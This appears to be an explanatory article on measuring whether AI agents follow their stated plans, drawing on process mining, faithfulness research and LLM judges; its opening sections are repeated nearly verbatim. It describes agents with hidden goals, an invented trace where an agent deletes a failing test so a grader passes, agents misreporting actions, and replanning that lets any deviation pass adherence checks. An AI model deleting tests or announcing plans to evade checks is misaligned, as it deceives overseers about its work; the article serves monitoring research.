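# Checking whether AI agents do what their stated plans say

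## What is compared: declared plans and action traces

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps, using commands or tool calls. For example, a coding agent opens files, edits them and runs tests, and a customer-service agent looks up bookings and changes them. Agents often have a plan, which either the developer put in the prompt or the agent wrote before starting. The software around the model keeps an action trace, the ordered record of what the agent did in one run. A divergence is any difference between the plan and the trace, such as a skipped step, an added step or a changed order. Someone who reads an agent's plan and lets the agent proceed is relying on the divergence being small, or at least harmless.

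### The agent loop

Many agents run some version of a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described. At step *t* the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as the contents of a file or an error message, and picks an action $a_t$. Its choice depends on the context, which is everything it has seen and done so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The model works as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which gives each possible action $a_t$ a probability in the context $c_t$. Yao and colleagues expanded the agent's choices from $A$, the actions that the environment accepts, to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the set of possible pieces of language. They called a piece of text from $L$ a thought. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, which later choices depend on.

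Plans enter the loop as thoughts. A thought can break a task into subgoals, track which ones are finished, or revise the rest of the plan after something goes wrong (an explicit revision is called replanning). In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, Yao and colleagues gave the model worked examples with a few such thoughts at useful points. With the best of these prompts, the agent completed 71% of the games, against 45% with the best prompt that showed only actions. Writing thoughts therefore helped, but we can't tell from this result whether any particular planned step caused the action that followed it.

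Nothing in the basic loop compares the next action with the plan. The plan is in the context with the file contents, error messages and earlier thoughts, and the model conditions on all of it at once.

### Instructed plans, declared plans and single-step reasoning

An instructed plan comes from the developer or user. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work on a code repository. Its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the task, sets out a routine for fixing bugs: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues call this plan "advisory" because the program doesn't enforce it. They suspect that the plan's influence fades as a run gets longer and the context fills up.

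A declared plan is the list of steps an agent writes down before taking them. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements. In the first, the agent ran its loop without writing a plan. In the second, it wrote a plan and then ran the same loop with the plan in its context. In the third, it chose a type of plan, and a separate program built for that type controlled the order of execution. Because the program enforces the order in the third arrangement, a good match between plan and actions there is due to the program. Only the second arrangement shows whether the agent itself follows its plan, because the agent can see the plan and is free to ignore it.

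A divergence means something different depending on which kind of plan is in use. An agent that departs from an instructed plan has set aside someone else's advice, perhaps for a good reason, while an agent that departs from its declared plan has wrongly predicted its own actions. A single run can also follow one plan and diverge from the other. For example, if the developer asks for a test that reproduces the bug, but the agent declares that it will read, patch and validate, and then does so, its trace matches the declared plan and diverges from the instructed one.

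Agents also write reasoning just before a single action, which is easy to mistake for a plan. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, examined this kind of reasoning in simulated poker. In one hand, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the chance it needed to justify calling at 0.167. It restated its rule to raise whenever the estimate exceeded the requirement by more than 0.05, so it should have raised. Instead, it announced a call because the hand was weak, and then called. Wang therefore separates the link between reasoning and stated conclusion from the link between conclusion and action. In this hand, the action matched the conclusion, but the conclusion did not follow from the reasoning. A measure built for plans would have had little to assess, because there was no sequence of steps to skip or reorder.

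Some agents write no visible plan. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) built automated judges for several aspects of agent behaviour, including plan adherence, which is whether the agent's actions carry out its stated plan. One of their datasets came from a coding agent whose record contained no explicit high-level plan, so they did not use the plan-adherence judge on that dataset.

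### Three questions about a plan

People who ask whether an agent "followed its plan" may have any of three questions in mind.

- **Did the actions match the plan?** This is a question about conformance. Answering it takes the plan, the trace and some way of deciding which action counts as which step.
- **Did the plan cause the actions?** This is a question about faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the action. It concerns what the agent would have done with a different plan or with none, and a single trace does not contain that.
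- **Did the plan state the agent's real aim?** This is a question about hidden goals, meaning aims that guide an agent's actions and that its stated plan and reasoning leave out.

An agent's actions can match a plan that had little influence on them. When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from SWE-agent's prompt, one of their four models, Devstral-small, still went through most of the same routine in the same order, presumably because it had learned the routine in training. A close match from that model on that task is therefore weak evidence that the plan affected its actions. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, followed the plan less closely than the other models did, but its success rate fell substantially without the plan, so the plan seems to have influenced the agent even though the agent didn't carry it out.

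*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) raises the same worry about plans that agents write for themselves, citing earlier evidence that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may be after-the-fact justifications with no causal part in the outcome. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports three cases in which a model correctly stated that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway. In the same paper, however, replacing part of the reasoning text or inserting a single suggested action strongly changed which action the model preferred. The text can therefore influence the action, even though the model sometimes acts against what the text plainly implies. Faithfulness seems to be a matter of degree, and measuring it requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the plan or reasoning.

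The hidden-goal question remains open even when the answers to the other two are yes. Two coding agents might both declare "read the code, write a test, patch, run the tests", while one is trying to repair the bug and the other is trying to get a passing test report by any means. On an easy bug, repair is also the quickest way to a passing report, so both agents carry out every step, do so because of the plan they wrote, and leave similar traces. The trace might show which agent is which only when the two aims call for different actions. Even then, a divergence from the plan doesn't imply a hidden goal, because an agent may change course for an ordinary reason, such as finding a file missing.

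The term "goal fulfillment" can be misleading. Jia and colleagues use it to score whether the agent satisfied the user's goal, not to identify what the agent was trying to achieve.

### Where the tools come from

Methods for checking whether an agent followed its plan come largely from process mining, a field that began in the late 1990s and analyses event records from business software. One branch, conformance checking, compares these records with a model of the intended procedure. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) defines the basic terms. An event records which activity happened, when, and in which case. A trace is the ordered sequence of all events in one case, and an event log is a collection of traces. A process model describes the sequences of activities that the organisation allows.

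The standard example in *Process Mining Handbook*, edited by van der Aalst and Carmona (2022), is a bank's loan procedure. A customer submits an application and the bank accepts it for processing. A worker finalises the application while the bank selects an offer and sends it. The customer then returns the offer, and the bank approves or declines the loan. A recorded case that follows this procedure fits the model. If the event for finalising the application is missing, the case deviates at that point, and process mining methods can locate and quantify the deviation. The handbook's caution about interpreting mismatches also applies to agents. The log and the model only represent what happened and what should happen, so a mismatch may come from an outdated model or from a logging system that omits an activity for privacy reasons.

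For agents rather than loans, the case is a run, the event is a tool call or command, and the process model is the plan. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) takes roughly this approach, with formal rules about which tool calls must occur and in what order. Unlike a bank, which writes its procedure once and holds thousands of cases to it, an agent with a declared plan writes a new standard for every run and decides how demanding that standard will be.

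Research on faithfulness developed separately, in work on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before an answer or action. As Wang recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a misleading feature of a prompt could sway a model's answer without being mentioned in the model's explanation. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, reworded it or added mistakes to it. Unlike conformance checking, both studies deliberately changed the prompt or the reasoning. Evidence about hidden goals draws on research into both faithfulness and conformance checking, though neither was designed to supply it.

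### A running example

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a reported bug, and its plan has four steps:

- **N**: read the code
- **R**: write a failing test that reproduces the bug
- **P**: patch the code
- **V**: run the tests

The letters are those Liu and colleagues use to label the phases of SWE-agent's plan. Their V covers only tests that the agent wrote itself, whereas V here means running whatever tests the repository contains. Two runs with this plan produce two traces.

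| | Actions in order |
|---|---|
| Plan | N, R, P, V |
| Trace A | N, P, X, V |
| Trace B | R, N, P, V |

In trace A, an invented case, the agent reads the code, patches it, deletes a failing test (X), and runs the remaining tests. It never wrote a test of its own, so the one it deleted already existed. In trace B, the agent writes its test from the bug report before reading any code, then continues as planned. Liu and colleagues show a real run like trace B, in which the agent spent four steps on a test to reproduce the bug before looking for the relevant files. Its patch did not fix the bug.

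Most readers will find trace A more worrying than trace B, less because of how far it strays from the plan than because X removes evidence that the patch may not work. But X has innocent explanations, such as that the test might have checked behaviour that the bug report asked the agent to change. The four letters do not record the agent's aim, so they cannot settle whether it deleted the test for that reason or to get a clean result.

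### Why task success cannot answer the questions

Most benchmarks for agents score the end of a run, for instance whether the bug is gone or the booking is correct. Success doesn't show that the plan worked as written, because, as Oota and colleagues point out, an agent can also succeed by a wasteful route, from memory or by luck. Memory is a serious possibility in coding, where the bug and its fix may have been in the model's training data. Failure is also ambiguous, since the agent may have abandoned a sound plan or followed a bad one exactly.

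Elkoussy and Perez describe two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Both start from the same prompt and end in the same correct answer. In one run, the agent searches the repository and reads the file, while in the other it answers from what it learned in training without looking anything up. A grader that checks only answers gives both runs full marks. The difference would show only once the code had changed and the remembered answer was out of date.

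This is common in customer-service tests, judging by *Beyond Task Completion*, in which Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench. In that benchmark, agents handle simulated airline and retail customers under written policies. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as breaking a policy, misreporting data or claiming an action the agent had not performed. I would not rely on the exact range.

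## What is compared: declared plans and action traces

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment through commands or tool calls, over many steps. A coding agent opens files, edits them and runs tests. A customer-service agent looks up bookings and changes them. An agent often has a plan, which its developer put in the prompt or the agent wrote before starting. The software around the model keeps an action trace, the ordered record of what the agent did in one run. A divergence is any difference between the plan and the trace, such as a skipped step, an added step or a changed order. Someone who reads an agent's plan and lets it proceed is relying on any divergence being small, or at least harmless.

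### The agent loop

Many agents run some version of a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described. At step *t* the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as the contents of a file or an error message, and picks an action $a_t$. Its choice depends on the context, which is everything it has seen and done so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The model works as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which assigns a probability to each possible action $a_t$ in the context $c_t$. Yao and colleagues let the agent choose from $A \cup L$, where $A$ is the set of actions the environment accepts and $L$ is the set of all pieces of language. They called a piece of language from $L$ a thought. A thought does not change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context, which later choices depend on.

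Plans enter the loop as written thoughts, which can break a task into subgoals, track which ones remain, or replan after something goes wrong. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, Yao and colleagues gave the model worked examples with a few such thoughts at useful points. With the best of these prompts, the agent completed 71% of the games, against 45% for the best prompt that showed only actions. Writing thoughts helped, but the result does not show whether any particular planned step caused the action that followed it.

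The basic loop also has no step that compares the next action with the plan. The plan is in the context along with file contents, error messages and earlier thoughts, and the model conditions on all of it at once.

### Instructed plans, declared plans and single-step reasoning

An instructed plan comes from the developer or user. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work on a code repository. Its system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before the task, lists the steps for fixing a bug: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues call this plan "advisory" because the program doesn't enforce it. They suspect that its influence fades as a run gets longer and the context fills up.

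A declared plan is the set of steps an agent says it will take, written before it acts. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements. In the first, the agent runs the loop without writing a plan. In the second, it writes a plan and then runs the same loop with the plan in its context. In the third, it chooses a type of plan, and a separate program for that type controls the order of execution. Because the program enforces the order in the third arrangement, a good match between plan and actions comes from the program. Only the second shows whether the agent follows its own plan, because the agent can see the plan and is free to ignore it.

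A divergence means different things for instructed and declared plans. An agent that departs from an instructed plan has set aside someone else's advice, perhaps for a good reason, whereas one that departs from its declared plan has wrongly predicted its own actions. The same trace can also fit the declared plan but diverge from the instructed one, as when the developer asks for a reproducing test but the agent declares that it will read, patch and validate, and then does exactly that.

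Agents also write reasoning just before a single action, which is easy to mistake for a plan. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, examined this kind of reasoning in simulated poker. In one hand, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the chance it needed to justify a call at 0.167. It restated its rule, which was to raise whenever the estimate exceeded the requirement by more than 0.05, so it should have raised. Instead, it announced a call because its hand was only marginal, and then called. Wang separates the link from the reasoning to the stated conclusion from the link between the conclusion and the action. In this hand, the agent acted on its conclusion, but the conclusion did not follow from its reasoning. A measure designed for plans would have had little to check, because there was no sequence of steps to skip or reorder.

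Some agents write no visible plan. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) built automated judges for several aspects of agent behaviour, including one for plan adherence, meaning whether the agent's actions carry out its stated plan. They left this judge out for one dataset because the coding agent that produced it recorded no explicit high-level plan.

### Three questions about a plan

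People who ask whether an agent "followed its plan" may be asking any of three questions. The first is about conformance, or whether the actions matched the plan. Answering it takes the plan, the trace and a way to decide which action counts as which step. The second is whether the plan caused the actions. This is a question about faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the action. Answering it requires knowing what the agent would have done with a different plan or with none, which a single trace does not show. The third is whether the plan stated the agent's real aim or the agent had hidden goals, meaning aims that guide its actions but are missing from its stated plan and reasoning.

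An agent's actions can match a plan that had little influence on them. When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from SWE-agent's prompt, Devstral-small, one of their four models, still followed the same routine in most runs, presumably because it had learned the routine in training. A close match from that model on that task is weak evidence that the plan had any effect. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan less closely than the other models did, yet its success rate fell substantially without it, so the plan seems to have influenced the agent even though the agent did not carry it out.

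*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the plans an agent writes for itself, and its reasons for using a tool, may also be plausible after-the-fact justifications that have no causal effect on the outcome. Written reasoning can still affect what an agent does. In experiments reported in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), replacing part of the reasoning text, or inserting a single suggested action, strongly changed which action the model preferred. The paper also reports three cases in which a model correctly noted an obstacle in one direction and chose that direction anyway. Faithfulness therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and measuring it requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the plan or the reasoning.

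An agent that follows its plan, and acts because of it, may still have a hidden goal. For example, two coding agents might both declare "read the code, write a test, patch, run the tests", while one aims to fix the bug and the other aims to get a passing test report by any available means. On an easy bug, a fix is also the quickest way to get a passing report, so the traces look alike. A reviewer might be able to tell the agents apart from their traces only when the two aims call for different actions. A divergence from the plan doesn't imply a hidden goal either, because an agent may change course for an ordinary reason, such as a missing file.

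The term "goal fulfillment" can be misleading. Jia and colleagues' score measures whether the agent satisfied the user's goal, which is separate from what the agent itself was trying to do.

### Where the tools come from

The methods for measuring conformance come largely from process mining, a field that began in the late 1990s and analyses the event records that business software produces. One branch, conformance checking, compares those records with a model of the intended procedure. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic terms. An event records which activity happened, when, and in which case. A trace is the ordered list of all events in one case, and an event log is a collection of traces. A process model describes the sequences of activities that the organisation allows.

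The chapter on conformance checking in *Process Mining Handbook* (2022), edited by van der Aalst and Carmona, uses a bank's loan procedure as an example. A customer submits an application and the bank accepts it for processing. A worker finalises the application while, in parallel, the bank selects and sends an offer. The customer returns the offer, and the bank then approves or declines the loan. A recorded case that follows all these steps fits the model. If the event for finalising the application is missing, the case deviates from the model, and an analyst can locate and quantify the deviation. The chapter also gives a caution that applies to agents. The log and the model only represent the process, so a mismatch may come from an outdated model or from a logging system that omits an activity for privacy reasons.

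To move from loans to agents, one treats a run as a case, a tool call or command as an event, and the plan as the process model. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) does roughly this, using formal rules for which tool calls must occur and in what order. Unlike a bank, which writes its procedure once and checks many cases against it, an agent with a declared plan writes a new standard for every run and decides how demanding that standard is.

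Work on faithfulness developed separately, in research on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before an answer or action. As Wang recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a biasing feature of a prompt could sway a model's answer without appearing in the model's explanation. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, reworded it or added mistakes to it. Both groups deliberately changed either the prompt or the reasoning, whereas conformance checking involves no such changes.

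### A running example

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a reported bug and plans to read the code (N), write a failing test that reproduces the bug (R), patch the code (P), and run the tests (V). The letters come from Liu and colleagues, who use them to label the phases of SWE-agent's plan. Their V covers only tests that the agent wrote itself, but here it means running whatever tests the repository contains. Two runs with this plan produce two traces.

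| | Actions in order |
|---|---|
| Plan | N, R, P, V |
| Trace A | N, P, X, V |
| Trace B | R, N, P, V |

In trace A, an invented case, the agent reads the code, patches it, deletes a failing test (X) and runs the remaining tests. The agent never wrote a test, so the one it deleted existed before the run. In trace B, the agent writes its test from the bug report before reading any code, then continues as planned. Liu and colleagues show a real run like trace B, in which the agent spent four steps on a test to reproduce the bug before it looked for the relevant files, and its patch did not fix the bug.

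Most readers will find trace A more worrying than trace B, less because of how far it strays from the plan than because X removes evidence that the patch may not work. But X also has innocent explanations. For example, the test might have checked behaviour that the bug report asked the agent to change. The four letters do not show whether the agent's aim in deleting the test was to follow the bug report or to get a clean result.

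### Why task success cannot answer the questions

Most benchmarks for agents score the end of a run, for instance whether the bug is gone or the booking is correct. Success does not show that the plan worked as written because, as Oota and colleagues point out, an agent can also succeed by an inefficient route, from memory or by chance. Memory is a serious possibility in coding, where the model may have seen the bug and its fix in training. Failure is just as hard to interpret, since the agent may have abandoned a sound plan or followed a bad one exactly.

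Elkoussy and Perez describe two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Both start from the same prompt and end in the same correct answer. In one run the agent searches the repository and reads the file, while in the other it looks nothing up and answers from what it learned in training. A grader that checks only the answers gives both runs full marks. The difference would show up only once the code had changed and the remembered answer was out of date.

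Such cases may be common. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, where agents handle simulated airline and retail customers under written policies. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as breaking a policy, misreporting data or claiming an action the agent had not performed. The exact range warrants some caution because GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the three agents judged, and a manual review found that some of the benchmark's task definitions left out legitimate ways to complete the task. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a plainer violation on the related τ² benchmark, where the instructions forbade agents to write to the user and call a tool in the same message. Claude agents did so in 128 of 140 traces. The benchmark's score does not reflect this, because the final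 state of the database can still be correct.

These studies concern how an agent reached its result, so they are relevant to conformance. Success is even weaker evidence about whether the plan caused the agent's actions, since an agent that consulted its plan at every step and one that ignored it and acted from habit can submit the same patch. The score may also reward the wrong aim. If the grader in the running example runs only the tests left in the repository, trace A succeeds because the agent deleted the failing test.

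## Matching plan steps to logged actions

To score how closely an agent followed its plan, an evaluator must first decide what counts as an event, what the plan allows, and which events carry out which steps. In the running example, the letters N, R, P and V were given, but a real log holds commands, file contents and error messages, and a real plan is usually a few lines of English. The same run can be scored as a match or a divergence depending on these choices.

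### From raw logs to an event log

According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the log of one long agent task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Logs also have no common format. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that existing frameworks record different things, and that general standards such as OpenTelemetry, a set of conventions for recording what software does, provide only building blocks.

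Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth (2025), in *COMPASS*, built an event log for an agent that turns questions about the semiconductor supply chain into database queries. The agent has three tools: "search" finds entities by keyword, "describe" fetches facts about an entity, and "query" runs a finished query. They asked 69 questions ten times each, which gave 690 runs, and converted every run into a case. The start of one case might look like this (the values are invented):

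| Run | Activity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| question 17, run 3 | search | 10:02:11 |
| question 17, run 3 | describe | 10:02:19 |
| question 17, run 3 | query | 10:02:40 |

COMPASS then offers three optional operations. Aggregation merges small events into larger ones, enrichment adds information such as the type of an error, and slicing divides the log into groups to compare. Dorsch and colleagues sliced their log by outcome. In unsuccessful runs, the agent went straight from searching to querying 14% of the time, compared with 9% in successful ones. The agent had judged which runs succeeded, so I would investigate that comparison further before relying on it. They then added rules about permitted actions to the prompt, and these premature queries fell from 10% to 5%.

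An event in COMPASS can be an action, a thought or an observation. Anyone checking whether an agent followed its plan should distinguish between them. If the thought "now I will run the tests" is logged as an action, the agent gets credit for a step it has only announced.

The choice of labels matters even when the log contains only actions. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a calculator program 290 times on the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. The program has a manager agent that delegates, an agent that breaks up expressions, and a calculator agent that calls a tool for each operation. Each row of their log is one tool call. The run number identifies the trace, and the activity label joins the agent's name to the tool's name. With these labels, they could see that in most runs the manager did arithmetic itself, although its instructions were only to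 delegate. They could not have seen this if the labels had named only the tool.

An earlier preprint of the same study by Fournier and colleagues instead describes the agent as the log's trace identifier. Taken literally, that would join each agent's calls from all 290 runs into one trace, making it impossible to check the order of steps within a run.

*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents that must follow regulated procedures, numbers every event in order and records whether the customer, the agent or the surrounding software initiated it. It also keeps submissions that the software blocked, such as an agent's attempt to skip a required confirmation, which a log of completed actions would omit.

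### From a free-text plan to a model

The other half of the comparison is a model of what the plan allows. Suppose the coding agent writes a slightly richer plan than before:

*Read the bug report and the relevant code. Write a failing test. Patch the code and run the tests, repeating until they pass. If the fix changes documented behaviour, update the documentation.*

Let B stand for reading the report and D for updating the documentation. One reasonable model is

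$$(B \parallel N) \rightarrow R \rightarrow (P \rightarrow V)^{+} \rightarrow (D \mid \text{skip})$$

The arrow means "then", and the parallel bars mean both steps must happen, in either order. The plus sign means one or more rounds of patching and testing, and the upright bar marks a choice. The model allows B, N, R, P, V and N, B, R, P, V, P, V, D, as well as infinitely many longer runs.

The log lacks the information needed to check the plan's two conditions. "Until they pass" depends on the test result, which the label V doesn't include. Unless someone adds that result to the log, a run that stops after a failing test fits the model. "If the fix changes documented behaviour" is harder to check, because no event records whether it does. The model can only make D optional, so a run in which the agent should have updated the documentation but didn't also fits.

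The modeller also has to guess how strictly the agent meant the order of its steps. People usually treat a numbered list as a sequence, in which case trace B (R, N, P, V) diverges from the four-step plan. If the agent meant only that reading and test-writing both come before the patch, trace B fits.

Plans that include alternative steps can also cause matching errors. Oota and colleagues print a plan from the household game ALFWorld for heating a tomato and throwing it away, with one path for a tomato in the fridge and another for a tomato on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato from there. A model that treats the two paths as a sequence would require two tomatoes, while one that treats them as a choice would require only the countertop path. The agent didn't finish that path either, since none of the twenty actions listed takes the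 tomato to the bin.

A language model can do much of the translation. *Process Modeling With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system that turns a text description into a process model with choices, loops and a partial order, in which only some steps have a fixed order. The system then converts this model into a Petri net or a BPMN diagram, two standard notations for processes. Its intermediate language guarantees soundness, which means, among other things, that every part of the model can be reached in some run. But a sound model can still misrepresent the plan. Elkoussy and Perez, who write rules for tool calls in temporal logic (a formal language for order in time), point to a persistent "grounding problem" in translating English into such logic. The translator must link each phrase to particular events, which is difficult when a phrase such as "the relevant code" does not name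 a file.

Fournier and colleagues ask whether the developer intended the branches that the plan never mentions. In their calculator program, either the calculator agent or the manager might do the addition after a division. They gave a language model the program's instructions and asked it to find a sentence that accounts for the split. The model found a sentence specifying that addition follows division, but none specifying which agent should do the addition. This approach needs many runs under the same specification. For a 95% chance of seeing a branch that occurs in 1% of runs, one needs about 299 runs. A declared plan often governs a single run, so the modeller can rely only on the plan's wording.

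### How detail changes the match

The agent could have written the four-step plan at three levels of detail. The vaguest version is "fix the bug". The middle one is N, R, P, V. The most detailed is a list of commands: open `src/dates.py`, create `tests/test_leap.py`, run that test, edit `src/dates.py`, run all the tests.

Traces A and B are the same as before, and any of these steps they contain use exactly these commands. In a third run, trace C, the agent finds the faulty function with a text search instead of opening the file, names its test `tests/test_feb29.py`, and otherwise follows the four-step plan. The table shows how many steps the agent carries out in the planned order in each trace.

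| Plan | Trace A (N, P, X, V) | Trace B (R, N, P, V) | Trace C (N, R, P, V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix the bug" | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Four steps | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Five commands | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

"Fix the bug" matches any run that edits the code, including the one that deletes a failing test. No run matches the full list of commands. Trace C follows the four-step plan perfectly but matches the list least closely, because it uses a different search tool and a different file name, neither of which would matter to someone who had approved the plan.

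The middle level works here because its steps describe purposes that a reader can recognise in several different commands. There are three main ways to match commands to those purposes.

### Hand-written rules and tags

Liu and colleagues wrote rules that map each of the coding agent's actions to a phase. Looking through files and directories counts as N, and editing application code as P. Creating or running a new test counts as R if it comes before the first edit and V if it comes after a patch. When the agent runs a block of Python, the rules search the code for signs of a test, such as assertions or imports of testing libraries. Actions that fit no phase, such as checking dependencies, are labeled "General".

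These rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they contain decisions that a reader of the scores may not notice. An agent that writes its first test after patching gets V and no R, regardless of the test's purpose. Under these rules, V excludes the repository's existing tests, so trace A would lack both R and V. Its deletion of the failing test (X) is the action a reviewer most needs to see, but it isn't an edit to application code, so it would probably get the least informative label, "General", along with the dependency checks.

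Plans that agents write themselves are harder to check, because the steps aren't known when the rules are written. Oota and colleagues first remove text that describes no action, then compare the intent and target of each remaining step with the logged actions. For example, "take mug from countertop" matches "take mug 1 from countertop 2". Their program looks for the best assignment of steps to actions that keeps both in order. A simpler program that paired each step with the first action that fits might match one step to a late action and leave no actions for the steps after it. Extra actions between matches aren't penalized, but a run passes only if every step that the program can score has a match in the right order.

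The check covers whether the agent attempted each planned step, and a separate evaluation covers whether the attempt succeeded. In one printed run, the agent has to put two pillows on a sofa. It issues a command to take the second pillow while apparently still holding the first, and has to take the second again later. The first attempt looks like the planned step even if it had no effect in the game. Rules are also programs and can contain bugs, as the parser in Wang's poker study did.

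The developer can tell the agent to write a machine-readable tag such as "step 2" with each action, so that a program can read which step the agent thinks it is on instead of guessing. This depends on the agent complying. Jia and colleagues give an example in which the instructions required a closing tag at the end of the plan and the agent left it out. More seriously, a tag is the agent's own account of its action. An agent can write "step 2: failing test" above a command that does something else, and a program that relies on the tag will record a match.

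A tag from the surrounding software is better evidence. In the third arrangement that Oota and colleagues tested, the controlling program records each step it dispatches, so the order is known without any matching. The record doesn't show whether the agent completed the step.

### A language model as judge

A judge is a language model that reads the plan and the trace and assesses how well they match. It can count both a text search and opening a file as reading the code, whereas someone writing matching rules would have to anticipate these cases. Jia and colleagues developed the most fully documented judge, using Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. They tested it on 117 runs of a research agent in which a manager plans the work and delegates to a search agent that makes its own plans.

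The judge first extracts the plan by looking for sections labelled PLAN. It takes the first as the initial plan and treats later ones as replans. If it finds none, it may infer a plan from the agent's planning notes or to-do list. If that fails, it must report that it cannot find a plan. The prompt forbids using the agent's actions to fill gaps in the plan, because a plan reconstructed from those actions would automatically match them.

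The judge then lists deviations, cites the place in the trace where each occurs, and gives a score from 0 to 3:

- **3** means the agent completed every step. Any departure had an explicit justification and an unforeseen external cause, and the agent followed any revised plan exactly.
- **1 and 2** cover runs that followed most of the plan, with minor departures that have plausible explanations. Jia and colleagues left the border between these two scores loose on purpose.
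- **0** means the agent omitted, reordered or replaced several steps without a meaningful attempt to explain.

In one example of a deviation, the plan's first step was to locate a climate report with the search agent. The agent instead tried to open a file at a path it had written in without finding the file first.

The top score depends partly on the agent's explanations. If two agents skip the same step, the one that gives a convincing reason may score higher. This makes sense for debugging, where developers want agents to adapt to broken tools. It is a weakness when the stated reasons may be unfaithful, because the judge can check them only against the agent's text and the trace.

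A separate judge scores plan quality, also from 0 to 3, based on whether the steps are necessary, feasible and suited to the available tools. An agent that faithfully carries out a bad plan therefore scores high on adherence and low on quality. Jia and colleagues gave the quality judge the whole trace and told it to disregard the execution when assessing the initial plan. Oota and colleagues, who adapted the two scales, withheld the execution from the judge, which seems safer. They also never let a model judge its own runs.

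Jia and colleagues tested their adherence judge against human scores on 59 held-out runs. One person scored each run and another verified the scores. Judge and human agreed on 86.4% of runs after scores of 1 and 2 were merged into a single middle score, and the correlation on the original scale was 0.917. For plan quality, agreement was 69.5% and the correlation was 0.672. The team also ran the judge five times on the same traces to see how consistent its scores were. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.83 for adherence and 0.63 for quality. An automated rewrite of the quality prompt raised the alpha for quality to 0.81.

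The judge was worse at separating adherence errors from other errors. Human annotators had marked 281 errors in the test runs and classed 65 of them as adherence failures. The judge caught 89% of those, about 58, but only 52% of the errors it flagged were in that class. Jia and colleagues attribute the 52% figure partly to the small sample and partly to real errors that the annotators had missed. Their published figures also suggest that the judge finds errors reliably but classes too many of them as adherence failures. The reported accuracy of 78.7% works out only if it was calculated over only the 281 marked errors, so the roughly 53 false alarms must be real errors that annotators had put in another category, such as choosing the wrong tool.

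Other benchmarks give the judge a narrower job. *CXBench* uses fixed rules to check the order of required operations, and its judge must link each finding to a numbered event. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, the judge decides for every step which subgoals the agent was pursuing and whether it made progress on them, so one action can count toward two steps of a plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compares agents' plans with plans that people wrote, and checks separately whether each human step appears in the agent's plan and whether each of the agent's steps belongs in the human one. The same two checks are useful for traces, where the first finds the missing test in trace A and the second finds the deletion.

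### When the agent changes its plan

An agent that learns something new may rewrite the rest of its plan, and it would be odd to judge its later actions by the old one. Evaluators usually split the trace at each replan and compare each segment with the plan active at the time. The search agent that Jia and colleagues studied makes up to four tool calls, updates its plan, and repeats. Their judge checks each group of calls against the latest plan. Oota and colleagues used an adherence prompt with the same rule.

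Suppose the coding agent plans N, R, P, V, then reads the code (N) and finds that the repository has no way to run new tests. It writes a new plan to patch the code (P) and run the existing tests (V), and follows it, so the full trace is N, P, V. Comparing the trace with the original plan would count R as skipped. It seems right here to compare each action with the plan active at the time instead, which shows no skipped steps because the agent withdrew R before it was due.

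Trace A can also pass under the same rule. If the agent reads the code and then writes, "Patch the code, delete the outdated test, run the remaining tests," its next actions, P, X and V, match the new plan, and every stretch of the trace fits perfectly. The rule allows any change that the agent announces before acting on it, even a bad one. An agent that replans before every action can therefore hardly diverge. Oota and colleagues report adherence of 1.000 on ALFWorld for an executor that can revise the remaining plan after each step, and I suspect the revisions explain much of that score.

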